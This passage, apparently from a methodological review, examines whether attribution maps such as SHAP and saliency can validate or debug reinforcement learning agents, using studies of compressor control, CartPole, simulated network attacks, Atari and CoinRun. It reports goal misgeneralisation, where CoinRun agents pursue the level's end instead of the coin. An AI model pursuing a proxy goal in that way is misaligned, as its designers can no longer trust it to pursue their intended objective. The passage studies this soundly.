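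Judging maps by eye also makes it easy to change the standard. Pandev counts broad attention as a strength of the curious agents but describes DQN's broad activations as a sign of weak learning. A profile fixed in advance would at least require the same measure for both. The study reports some numbers, including a coverage of 37.6 percent for ICM and 28.1 percent for DQN, but doesn't test whether the agents' play depends on the highlighted objects. Pandev considers ICM's maps the most structured, but PPO and an agent that combined a different curiosity reward with a transformer network earned the highest and most stable game rewards.

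## When an attribution counts as evidence of domain knowledge

Engineers want to know whether they can trust a controller in conditions that its tests did not cover, and reward alone gives them little evidence of this. Suppose two compressor controllers save the same amount of energy on a test day. One raises its output when pressure is low or demand is about to rise. The other has learned the usual weekday sequence of compressor levels. The first should cope better with an unplanned night shift, because the balance between supply and consumption determines the tank pressure every day. An agent that relies on the same variables as engineers, and responds to them in the right direction, is therefore more credible than one known only to earn a good reward.

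That reasoning is sound. It supports the use of attributions as validation only if they can tell the two controllers apart.

### The compressor study as a validation

Bezold and colleagues make this case in more detail than most. They trained their agents in a simulation fitted to about two weeks of factory measurements, taken every five seconds, and ran the finished policy on recorded demand. The saving of about 4 percent came from a representative day, on which the policy also kept the average pressure lower than the installed controller did and stayed below the 8-bar limit. They leave tests over longer periods to later work.

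They then examined the policy in four versions of the plant: one compressor with a forecast of a single five-second step, and three compressors with one, three or five steps. They used three methods:

- *Input sweeps*: as described earlier, output rose with forecast demand at the lower pressures.
- *Gradients*: they averaged the absolute gradient of the output over 800 random states. Pressure came first in every version. The forecast hardly mattered with one compressor and mattered somewhat more with three.
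- *SHAP*: they averaged absolute scores over 120 states. Pressure again came first, usually followed by the first forecast value.

They also plotted signed SHAP scores for the plant with three compressors and a one-step forecast. Low pressure and high forecast demand raised the output, while high pressure and low forecast demand reduced it, and both relations were nearly linear. These two inputs usually contributed most in nine test cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high demand. The signs are the best attribution evidence, because a controller that pumped air into a full tank would have shown the opposite signs.

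Bezold and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned physically plausible control and anticipates demand. The evidence for anticipation is weaker. They attribute the energy saving to the lower average pressure, and a controller that aimed for lower pressure without a forecast might have saved as much. The first forecast value covers only the next five seconds, which is the interval the agent is choosing setpoints for, and later forecast values contributed less.

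### What would have counted against the agent

A validation needs some possible result that would have made the researchers doubt the agent. The explanations in the compressor study leave little room for one:

| Result | Explanation that Bezold and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| The forecast hardly matters with one compressor. | The agent follows a direct, reactive strategy. |
| The forecast strongly influences decisions in the larger plant. | The agent follows a predictive strategy. |
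| Compressor levels hardly matter. | Subordinate controllers carry out the setpoints, so the agent need not track the levels. |
| Compressor levels rival some forecast values in the larger plants. | Features interact more in complex systems. |
| A fixed-speed compressor that is off lowers the output, which seems counterintuitive. | Even its minimum output might exceed a low demand. |
| Compressor 1 ranks first after five training iterations. | The scores may reflect noise, arbitrary patterns or the initial weights. |

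Each explanation may be correct, and the researchers offer the one about the fixed-speed compressor with caution. But they counted only one ranking against an agent, and they already knew that agent was incompetent. They conclude from this comparison that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. Under that rule, people dismiss an odd ranking if the agent performs poorly and look for an explanation if it performs well, so the ranking never affects their verdict on the agent.

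The comparison is also ambiguous, because the trained agent in the same plant still ranks compressor 1 above the first forecast value under SHAP. The clearest difference is that the trained agent ranks pressure first. But this plant has only seven features, so if barely trained networks ranked them at random, one in seven would also put pressure first on average. A different random seed could have given the five-iteration agent a plausible ranking.

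A barely trained network is also too easy a comparison. Any controller that keeps the tank within its limits, even one that ignores the forecast, has to respond to pressure. A high rank for pressure can therefore help separate a competent agent from an incompetent one, but it can't show that a competent agent anticipates demand.

Bezold and colleagues could have named some unwelcome results before computing the scores. One reasonable choice would have been a higher score for the compressor level than for the first forecast value, which is the result they got.

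### Why the input sweeps are stronger evidence

Ranking inputs by average absolute score doesn't show whether each input raises or lowers the output. Let $p$ be how far pressure is below its target and $d$ how far demand is above its average. A controller that computes $2p+d$ and one that computes $-2p-d$ get identical rankings, although the second would shut the compressors down as the tank emptied. Varying either input while holding the other fixed would reveal the difference.

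Signed SHAP scores would also reveal it, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a score's sign need not match how the model's output changes when someone changes the input.

Sweeps also separate inputs that are normally correlated. In a running plant, compressors tend to run high when demand is high, so a controller that merely continued its current output would often seem to follow demand. Bezold and colleagues varied the forecast while keeping pressure and compressor levels fixed. The test could have failed, because a controller that ignored the forecast would have produced a flat line.

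Gradient rankings can also mislead when inputs have different ranges, because a gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change in an input. In the signed SHAP plots, the normalised pressure ranges from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast reaches nearly 1. If the forecast runs from 0 to 1 and both inputs have the same constant gradient, the forecast can move the output about 1.7 times as far as pressure can.

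The sweeps also have limits. Three of the five pressures were above the 8-bar limit that the agent normally stays within, and the single-compressor sweep went up to three times the demand that compressor could supply. The network also has a memory, so its response in a running plant may depend on earlier readings that a fixed test state doesn't reproduce. The sweeps also don't show that the agent looks beyond the next step. Keeping the first forecast value constant while changing the later ones would test that.

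### A pole angle that may be a cart position

An attribution can seem physically plausible even when the feature is mislabeled. In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025) present a software library that adds safety limits and attributions to reinforcement learning agents. They demonstrate it on CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained a deep Q-network for 200 episodes with a limit on the cart's speed and computed SHAP scores for its action values. The average scores were 0.416 for the pole's angle, 0.312 for its angular velocity, 0.192 for the cart's velocity and 0.065 for the cart's position.

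A heatmap of the scores over 50 episodes shows one row becoming dominant. Mishra and colleagues label that row "Feature 0 (pole angle)" and write that its growth fits physical intuition, since balancing a pole requires precise control of its angle. They take the trend as validation that SHAP agrees with domain knowledge.

The documented order of the inputs is different. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the environment, the four observations are:

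| Index | Documented observation | Label in the SafeRL-Lite plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cart position | Pole angle |
| 1 | Cart velocity | Pole angular velocity |
| 2 | Pole angle | None given |
| 3 | Pole angular velocity | None given |

Mishra and colleagues state that their software does not require changes to the original environment, and they describe no step that reorders the observations. If the heatmap follows the documented order, the feature that grew dominant is the cart's position, which has the lowest score in their list of averages. If they labeled the averages using the same mistaken order, the two highest scores belong to the cart's position and velocity. The labels may also be right, if the code does reorder the inputs. Determining which order was used would require the code that produced the plots, since the attributions don't show it.

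An attribution to the cart's position would have been just as easy to explain, because an episode ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, so a competent agent has to track its position. Beechey and colleagues likewise found a convincing explanation for two taxi coordinates that they had accidentally swapped. The growth over time is also weak evidence, since CartPole gives one point for every step and action values grow as the agent learns to balance the pole for longer.

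A sweep would again be more informative. One could hold the other three readings at zero and vary the input at index 2 from a 12-degree left lean to a 12-degree right lean. An agent that has learned to balance the pole should switch from pushing left to pushing right. Repeating the sweep at index 0 would show how the agent responds to the cart's position.

### An attacker that favours one probe

Changes in attributions between two checkpoints can also look like growing expertise. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, trained agents to attack simulated computer networks. They compared SHAP scores at episodes 10 and 25 for one action, a remote probe that checks whether a machine runs Linux. At episode 10, the scores were small and spread over many features. By episode 25, the feature for a successful Linux probe had a strong positive score, and features for failures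 had negative ones. The scale of the scores had also grown, which the researchers interpret as increased confidence.

Goel and colleagues use this comparison mainly to argue that SHAP provides only snapshots of learning, but it would also be weak evidence of expertise. At the start of the same 15 episodes, the raw scores of all the actions ranged from about −0.75 to 0.5. By the end, they ranged from about −7 to 7.5, a range nearly twelve times as wide. If SHAP explained the raw score of the probe, that growth alone could have enlarged every attribution, even if the agent still relied on the same features.

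The concentration on successful probes is more interesting, but it could come from an agent that has learned that probing works and moves on to machines it has not yet identified, or from one that repeats an action because it once brought a reward. A security expert would approve only of the first agent, since probing the same machine again reveals nothing new.

Growing confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of agent either. In another experiment, on a network of 500 machines, Goel and colleagues saw an agent come to favor its preferred action far more strongly than the alternatives between episodes 19 and 25. Its reward was still improving, but it had nearly stopped exploring, and its performance later collapsed. To tell them apart, a researcher could start an episode in which the attacker has already identified every reachable machine and count how often it probes again.

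### How far a result should change one's mind

The value of a result depends on how often it would occur if the claim were false. Let $L$ mean that the agent has learned the relation and $E$ that a test gives a certain result. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \text{not }L)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agent has learned a relation. The expected attribution pattern appears in 90 percent of agents that have learned it and 60 percent of those that have not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and seeing the pattern raises the engineer's estimate to 60 percent. If 90 percent of agents that have learned the relation pass a different test, but only 10 percent of the others do, the ratio is 9, and a pass raises the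 estimate from 50 to 90 percent.

| Evidence | Rate if learned | Rate if not learned | Belief if the result appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution pattern | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Discriminating test | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

These rates are invented, and Bezold and colleagues did not measure such rates for their controllers. But the example shows that a common pattern can be more informative when it is missing. Its absence lowers the engineer's belief by 30 points, while its presence raises it by only 10. The engineer gains this information only by counting the absence as evidence against the belief. If any ranking can be judged physically plausible, both rates are close to 100 percent, their ratio is 1 and the belief does not change.

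Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. Two independent patterns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a belief from 50 to 69 percent, and it would take six to pass 90 percent. Bezold and colleagues treat the agreement between SHAP and gradients as robust evidence, but both methods describe the same trained network. If gradients rank pressure first whenever SHAP does, the gradient ranking adds no further evidence. Agreement does give some protection against errors specific to one method.

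### The evidence that validation needs

The likelihood ratio is large when a result is likely if the agent has learned the relation and unlikely otherwise. Researchers have to look at both agents that have learned the relation and agents that haven't to know that the ratio is large.

**The prediction should be stated beforehand.** It should name the output, the states, the feature, the direction of the effect, its minimum size, and the results that would count against the agent. For the compressor controller, the prediction might be that raising the first forecast value from 50 to 80 percent of capacity, at 7.9 bar and with fixed compressor levels, raises the total setpoint by at least a tenth of its range. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to psychology, where researchers began to register hypotheses in advance after many published findings failed to replicate.

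*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a finding with what the same method finds in randomised or partly trained networks, instead of only with chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar effect in a language network with random weights, where a simple classifier could use its activations to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a film review was positive.

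For an agent, different controls rule out different explanations:

| Control for the compressor controller | What it would mean if the control showed the same pattern |
|---|---|
| Untrained agents with the same architecture | The architecture or the ranges of the inputs may produce the pattern. |
| Agents trained in a plant where a high forecast announces low demand | The sign of the forecast's score does not come from the relation in the plant. |
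| Agents that save as much energy after training with forecasts from random days | The pattern is typical of good control and does not show that an agent uses the forecast correctly. |

Weight randomisation tests check only whether the attributions depend on the trained weights. Researchers also need a positive control, such as a hand-written controller known to use the forecast. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a failed test means that the agent doesn't use the forecast or that the test is faulty.

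The most demanding control, and the one engineers most need, is to compare attributions across agents that perform equally well. Gross and colleagues' taxi networks behaved identically but had different feature rankings. They also cite earlier work on predicting the actions of self-driving cars, in which models with similar accuracy had substantially different explanations for the same predictions. When rankings vary this much among equally good models, good performance can't require a particular ranking.

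Estimating how often training produces a pattern takes several training runs, because a single agent shows only that the pattern is possible. Suppose 9 of 10 agents trained with real forecasts pass a test, and 1 of 10 control agents does. The estimated ratio of the pass rates is 9, but their 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 55 to almost 100 percent and from nearly 0 to about 45 percent. Using the low end of the first interval and the high end of the second, the ratio is only about 1.2. If the pass rates were the same but each group had 50 agents, this lower ratio would be about 3.6.

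Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) give an example of repeated measurement in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They summarised agents' behaviour as logical rules at many checkpoints and counted how many of the rules' conditions mention each feature. They repeated this with 10 seeds for a pair of warehouse robots and 5 for a game in which two agents try to keep a third away from a goal. Under one learned rule, an empty-handed robot moves forward when a shelf due for delivery is close ahead.

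Such rules can only use concepts that the researchers supplied, so they can look like domain knowledge even if the warehouse robots rely on a shortcut outside those concepts. The rules matched the robots' behaviour at a rate of just under 30 percent at the end of training, up from about 8 percent at the start. A feature's importance in the rules therefore describes a limited part of what the robots do. Veronese and colleagues have better evidence that their measurements are repeatable than that the robots follow the rules.

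**The intervention has to separate the experts' relation from the most likely shortcut**, so the two must call for different actions. In the compressor plant, an agent can keep the pressure steady by responding only to pressure, so ordinary operation doesn't show whether it anticipates demand. A researcher could feed it a forecast of a sharp rise in demand that never comes. An agent that uses the forecast would raise its output in advance and the pressure would climb, while one that only reacts to pressure would carry on as before. Control runs with an equally large false change in a reading that should not matter would show how much of the response comes from unfamiliar input alone.

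### Which recent studies come close

Studies from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these requirements:

| Study | Training runs | Controls | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezold and colleagues, compressors | One agent shown per version of the plant | One barely trained agent | Forecast changed at fixed pressure and levels |
| Mishra and colleagues, CartPole | One agent shown | None | None on single features |
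| Goel and colleagues, SHAP comparison | Two checkpoints of one agent | The earlier checkpoint | None on single features |
| Gross and colleagues, taxi | 100 networks | Networks with identical behaviour | A longer task, not aimed at one feature |
| Veronese and colleagues, warehouse | 10 seeds | Earlier checkpoints | Different warehouses, not aimed at one feature |
| Beylier and colleagues, Atari and Pong | 10 to 50 agents per group | Agents trained with other algorithms, rewards or memory sizes | Recoloured bricks in Breakout |

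Beylier and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard. They repeated their runs, made informative comparisons and changed the feature in question. However, their Breakout result showed a dependence on brightness that experts would not want. The compressor study has the most suitable intervention for a positive claim about domain knowledge, but it lacks repeated runs and a comparison with competent agents that lack the relation. Because its plant is a simulation, the missing experiments would mostly require computing time.

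## Whether attributions reveal faults in an agent

Engineers who monitor training often have a narrower aim than validation. They want to notice when an agent has gone wrong and find out why. An attribution that helps them do this is a debugging signal. It should reveal real faults, raise no false alarms, and point to a fixable cause. An agent has a fault if it behaves badly, or would do so in conditions it is likely to meet, so a strange heatmap is not in itself a fault.

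### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues planted a fault in agents to test whether their blur maps would reveal it. In three Atari games, they added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each action, and lit the pixel for the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained agents to copy the expert, which the agents could do by using the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents received the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game.

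After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell which ones had real hints by watching them play. The blur maps showed the difference clearly in all three games, because only the agents with real hints depended on the hint pixels.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

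| | Control agent | Hint-reading agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Video with saliency map | 18 | 8 | 5 |

With the maps, 68 percent of the students also named the hints as the hint-reading agent's main source of information. The maps therefore helped, although 13 of the 31 students still did not choose the control agent. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the videos a second time, since no group watched them twice without maps. But students generally commented that they had changed their minds because the agent attended to "the green dots".

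### From a low score to a cause

The same researchers examined agents with faults that nobody had planted. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played worse than people, and the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors but not the ghosts or Ms. Pac-Man. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, so the researchers thought the agents were using the corridors to locate Ms. Pac-Man. This led them to check the rewards, and they found an agent caught by a ghost received a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

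Here an attribution pointed to a possible cause that someone could fix. But the low score had already shown that there was a problem, and Greydanus and colleagues don't report training an agent with a penalty to see whether it learned to avoid ghosts. Their explanation may also be incomplete, because an agent that is caught repeatedly can't earn any more points once the game ends. That gives it some reason to avoid ghosts even without a penalty.

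### Faults that nobody suspects

The hint pixels were easy to detect because they appeared in every frame, never moved and had no role in the game. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers, not agents, to study how much harder it is to find a fault without knowing what to look for. In one task, a network estimated a person's age group from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty, and the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of that group. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85 percent of its predictions to that group. In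 a healthy network, the figure was below 10 percent.

They then measured how similar different heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0:

| Heatmaps compared | What a high value means | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | The method finds a known cue. | 0.65 | 0.81 |
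| Healthy network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | The method raises a false alarm. | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and healthy networks on images without the tag | An unknown cue stays hidden. | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Both methods marked the tag for the faulty network, but they also tended to mark it for the healthy network, which did not rely on it. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the two networks' guided backpropagation maps are much alike. Their gradient maps are less similar, with a score of 0.37, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own guide. That difference could be a warning if two healthy networks had more similar maps than this, but none of the measures compares two healthy networks.

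Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue people already suspect, but cannot reliably reveal an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Both papers compare faulty models with healthy ones, but an engineer who has just trained a new kind of agent may have no healthy version to compare it with.

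### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Attributions can also suggest how an agent would fail if it stopped detecting a certain object. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested such predictions in the platform game CoinRun, where the agent has to dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies and collect a coin at the end of each level. Their trained agent failed in about 1 in 200 levels.

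They scored the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of the pixels. If $A(x)$ is the list of activations for frame $x$, and $F$ computes the value estimate from them, the scores are

$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients with activations as the inputs and zero as the baseline. The software then reduced the layer's 32 channels to a few features. The researchers could match many features to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, by looking at the frames in which each feature was most active.

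These features helped to explain individual errors. In one failed level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted too far and hit the buzzsaw. The researchers also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. This search found a case in which the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. The attribution then helped to find the cause, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had apparently mistaken for a coin. The mistake was too brief to affect how the agent played.

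To test whether they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to a feature, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This hides the feature from the next layer and preserves everything at right angles to it. If the feature really detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should hit more buzzsaws but have no other new problems. Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

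| Version | Predicted increase | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | Buzzsaw | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | Enemy moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | Buzzsaw | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both predictions were largely right. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased, possibly because enemies can change direction. The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, causing about 39 percent as many extra buzzsaw failures as making them invisible did. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the researchers had not identified.

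The attributions explained the value estimate, but the edits changed the agent's behaviour. This can happen because the policy and the value estimate share every layer except the last. The results are strong evidence that the features do what the researchers thought, but weaker evidence that attributions find faults, because the edits created the faults. Hilton and colleagues leave open whether similar edits could improve a network.

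Their study also includes a fault that came from training. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only about 63 percent of new ones. The agents' features often responded to irrelevant background objects, which might have served as a warning. But when two researchers rated the features of the same network, one judged 52.5 percent interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. Testing the agents on new levels revealed the problem without requiring that judgement.

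### A coin in the wrong place

Testing an agent on new levels like those it trained on doesn't reveal every fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of a slightly different version of CoinRun, in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

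A count of collected coins can hide this fault. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Most of the coins the standard agent collected probably happened to lie in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the network responds to. They made gradient maps of the value estimate but not of the policy, so their other tests are the only evidence about the policy:

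| Test | Value estimate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The end wall was at least as prominent as the coin. | Not tested |
| 950 images with and without a coin | The coin made no discernible difference. | Not tested |
| Coin moved elsewhere | Not tested separately | The agent usually ran past the coin. |
| End wall made passable | The estimate was highest just before the wall. | The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. |

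The maps gave a useful hint by showing that the wall mattered to the value estimate. But they sometimes highlighted the coin too, which an engineer could have taken as a sign that the agent was seeking it. Langosco and colleagues say that, from the maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin.

The value estimate's response to the wall also wasn't a mistake, because the wall and the coin always appeared together in training and each correctly predicted the reward. Hilton and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their own agent. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for a long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same estimates on every normal level. A positive attribution to the coin therefore doesn't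 show that the agent would go after a coin somewhere else.

The value estimate was highest at the wall, but the agent kept moving right when it could pass through the wall. Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate would therefore have misdescribed the policy. An engineer who wants to know what an agent will do has to explain the policy's output and then test the agent's behaviour.

Some faults are difficult to see in any heatmap of pixels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A heatmap of the original maze could highlight the yellow line whether the agent was following the line's colour or its shape.

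Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failures in the coin problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could find them throughout the level.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate a classifier of dog breeds from 1, definitely not fit for use, to 5, definitely fit for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none: a heatmap from SmoothGrad, scores for concepts that someone has named in advance, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

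| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Heatmaps made people somewhat less confident in it, but the typical rating was still neutral. People who saw influential training images gave healthy and faulty models the same ratings.

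In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied an agent with a fault they had not planted. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four objects to attack. It had learned to estimate value separately for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts. Each of the 124 participants, none of whom had a background in AI, saw saliency maps, bars showing the predicted reward of each type, both, or neither.

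The agent often predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. The researchers traced this to training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore. Its estimates still allowed for such accidents after exploration had stopped. The eight participants who noticed the problem had all seen the reward bars, and nobody noticed it from saliency maps alone. This makes sense because a saliency map shows which inputs affect an estimate but not whether it is too high or too low.

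Anderson and colleagues did not ask participants to look for faults, so the study doesn't show how many would have found them if asked. It mainly measured how well people could describe the agent. People who saw both kinds of explanation described it significantly better than those who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). Saliency maps alone had only a marginal effect ($p = 0.086$). But at three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's choice, and people with neither were the best.

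Predicting an agent's normal behaviour would help a person notice when it goes wrong, but saliency maps don't always make prediction easier. Iyer and colleagues found that object saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what an agent would do in a Pac-Man game.

People also have to see the states where a fault appears. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that explaining single states requires choosing which ones to show. Its baseline samples states uniformly from the agent's play, as in an earlier user study by Huber and others, with five states in a Pac-Man summary. If a fault appears in 1 of every 200 states, five random states have about a 2.5 percent chance of including it.

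The user study of ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, tested whether people can follow a decision tree, not whether they can find a fault in the agent. Fifty participants received a tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent, worked out which action the tree would choose in four states, and rated how much they trusted it. High trust would be a good sign only if people trusted faulty agents less, which the study did not test. The published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, although the published tree begins by testing feature 13.

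The Ms. Pac-Man agent in ReShap's experiments was obviously faulty because it always took the same action. Counting its actions would have revealed the problem more quickly than its near-zero SHAP scores.

### How many alarms are real

Even an alarm that catches most faults can be wrong more often than right, because most checkpoints may be healthy. Suppose that 5 percent of checkpoints are faulty, and that an attribution alarm goes off for 80 percent of the faulty ones and 10 percent of the healthy ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then

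$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80 + 0.95\times 0.10} = \frac{0.040}{0.135}\approx 0.30$$

Out of 1,000 checkpoints, 50 are faulty. The alarm goes off for 40 of these and for 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so an engineer would investigate 135 checkpoints to find 40 faulty ones and would miss 10. If only 1 percent of checkpoints were faulty and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, about 7 percent of alarms would be real.

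Reducing false alarms makes an alarm more reliable than catching additional faults does. An alarm that caught every fault but went off for 10 percent of healthy checkpoints would be right 34 percent of the times it went off. If it caught 80 percent of faults and went off for 1 percent of healthy checkpoints, that figure would be 81 percent.

Monitoring many features makes false alarms more common. With 20 features, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 18 percent of healthy checkpoints would trigger at least one false alarm. A person who scans a heatmap for anything unusual is also checking many features, without knowing the rate of false alarms.

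A second test can make up for a weak alarm. Suppose the engineer follows each alarm with an experiment that confirms 90 percent of real faults and 5 percent of false alarms. Of the 135 checkpoints, the experiment would confirm 36 faulty ones and about 5 healthy ones, so 88 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. A second attribution method would often make the same errors as the first, so an experiment on the agent's behaviour is a better choice.

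### What a usable alarm needs

To judge whether an unusual attribution indicates a fault, engineers have to know how much attributions vary among healthy agents. That requires several training runs, scored at the same stage of training, on the same states and for the same output. If a new healthy run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all $n$ earlier healthy runs. An alarm set at the highest earlier score therefore needs 19 runs for a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 99 for 1 percent. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so 99 runs would take about 3,000 hours.

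The baseline runs must also be free of the fault. Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure with several random seeds. If an engineer had used ordinary CoinRun agents as the baseline, all of them would have relied on the end of the level, and a new agent with the same fault would have looked normal. Comparing runs can reveal a fault that is unusual among them but not one they all share. To find a shared fault, someone has to think of the right change to the environment, such as moving the coin.

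Engineers should choose the threshold before they see the new agent's scores, because almost any heatmap has something odd in it. The threshold should also reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm wastes an hour of simulation and a missed fault could damage a machine, it makes sense to accept many false alarms.

When an attribution suggests a fault, engineers still have to intervene to test whether the feature affects behaviour. In CoinRun, an engineer who sees a large attribution to the wall could move the coin away from the wall and count how often the agent runs past the coin. If the agent still goes for the coin, the attribution was misleading, or at least did not indicate this fault.

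The last requirement is a repair that removes the fault. For CoinRun, the engineer could continue training the agent with some coins in random places. A second copy should train for just as long on ordinary levels, to check whether extra training alone solves the problem. If only the first copy learns to seek the coin, the engineer has good evidence for the cause. The attribution should also return to the healthy range, but that isn't enough, since an agent's heatmap can change while its behaviour stays the same.

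## Attribution to internal features in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Companies and researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to solve mathematics problems. The model is then a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A single response can contain thousands of actions.

### Why attributions to the prompt fall short

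A language model uses its own earlier output as input as it writes. Suppose someone asks how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 12. The model works out 36 in its reasoning and repeats it as the final answer. The final 36 depends mostly on the earlier one, so a method that scores only the prompt's direct influence on the answer gives the 3 and the 12 scores near zero.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the indirect influence. They put the direct influences in a matrix $A$, scaled so that each generated token's influences sum to 1, and add up all the paths:

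$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

If 80 percent of the influence on the final 36 comes from the earlier 36, and the influence on the earlier 36 comes half from the 3 and half from the 12, then the 3 and the 12 each score $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The method sets negative influences to zero, so it can't show that a word made the answer less likely.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the signs. They explain the log-probability of a stored response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

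$$F(x;y)=\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They mask part of the prompt and divide the change in $F$ among the masked tokens. They keep the response fixed, although a model given the masked prompt might have responded differently, starting with the first word. Bezold and colleagues' compressor plots, which held pressure constant, had the same limitation.

Prompt attributions are also hard to use for tracking changes during training. Two checkpoints usually produce different responses, and a new behavior, such as starting a new paragraph for each step, may not correspond to any word in the prompt. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal features.

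### Sparse autoencoders and GRPO

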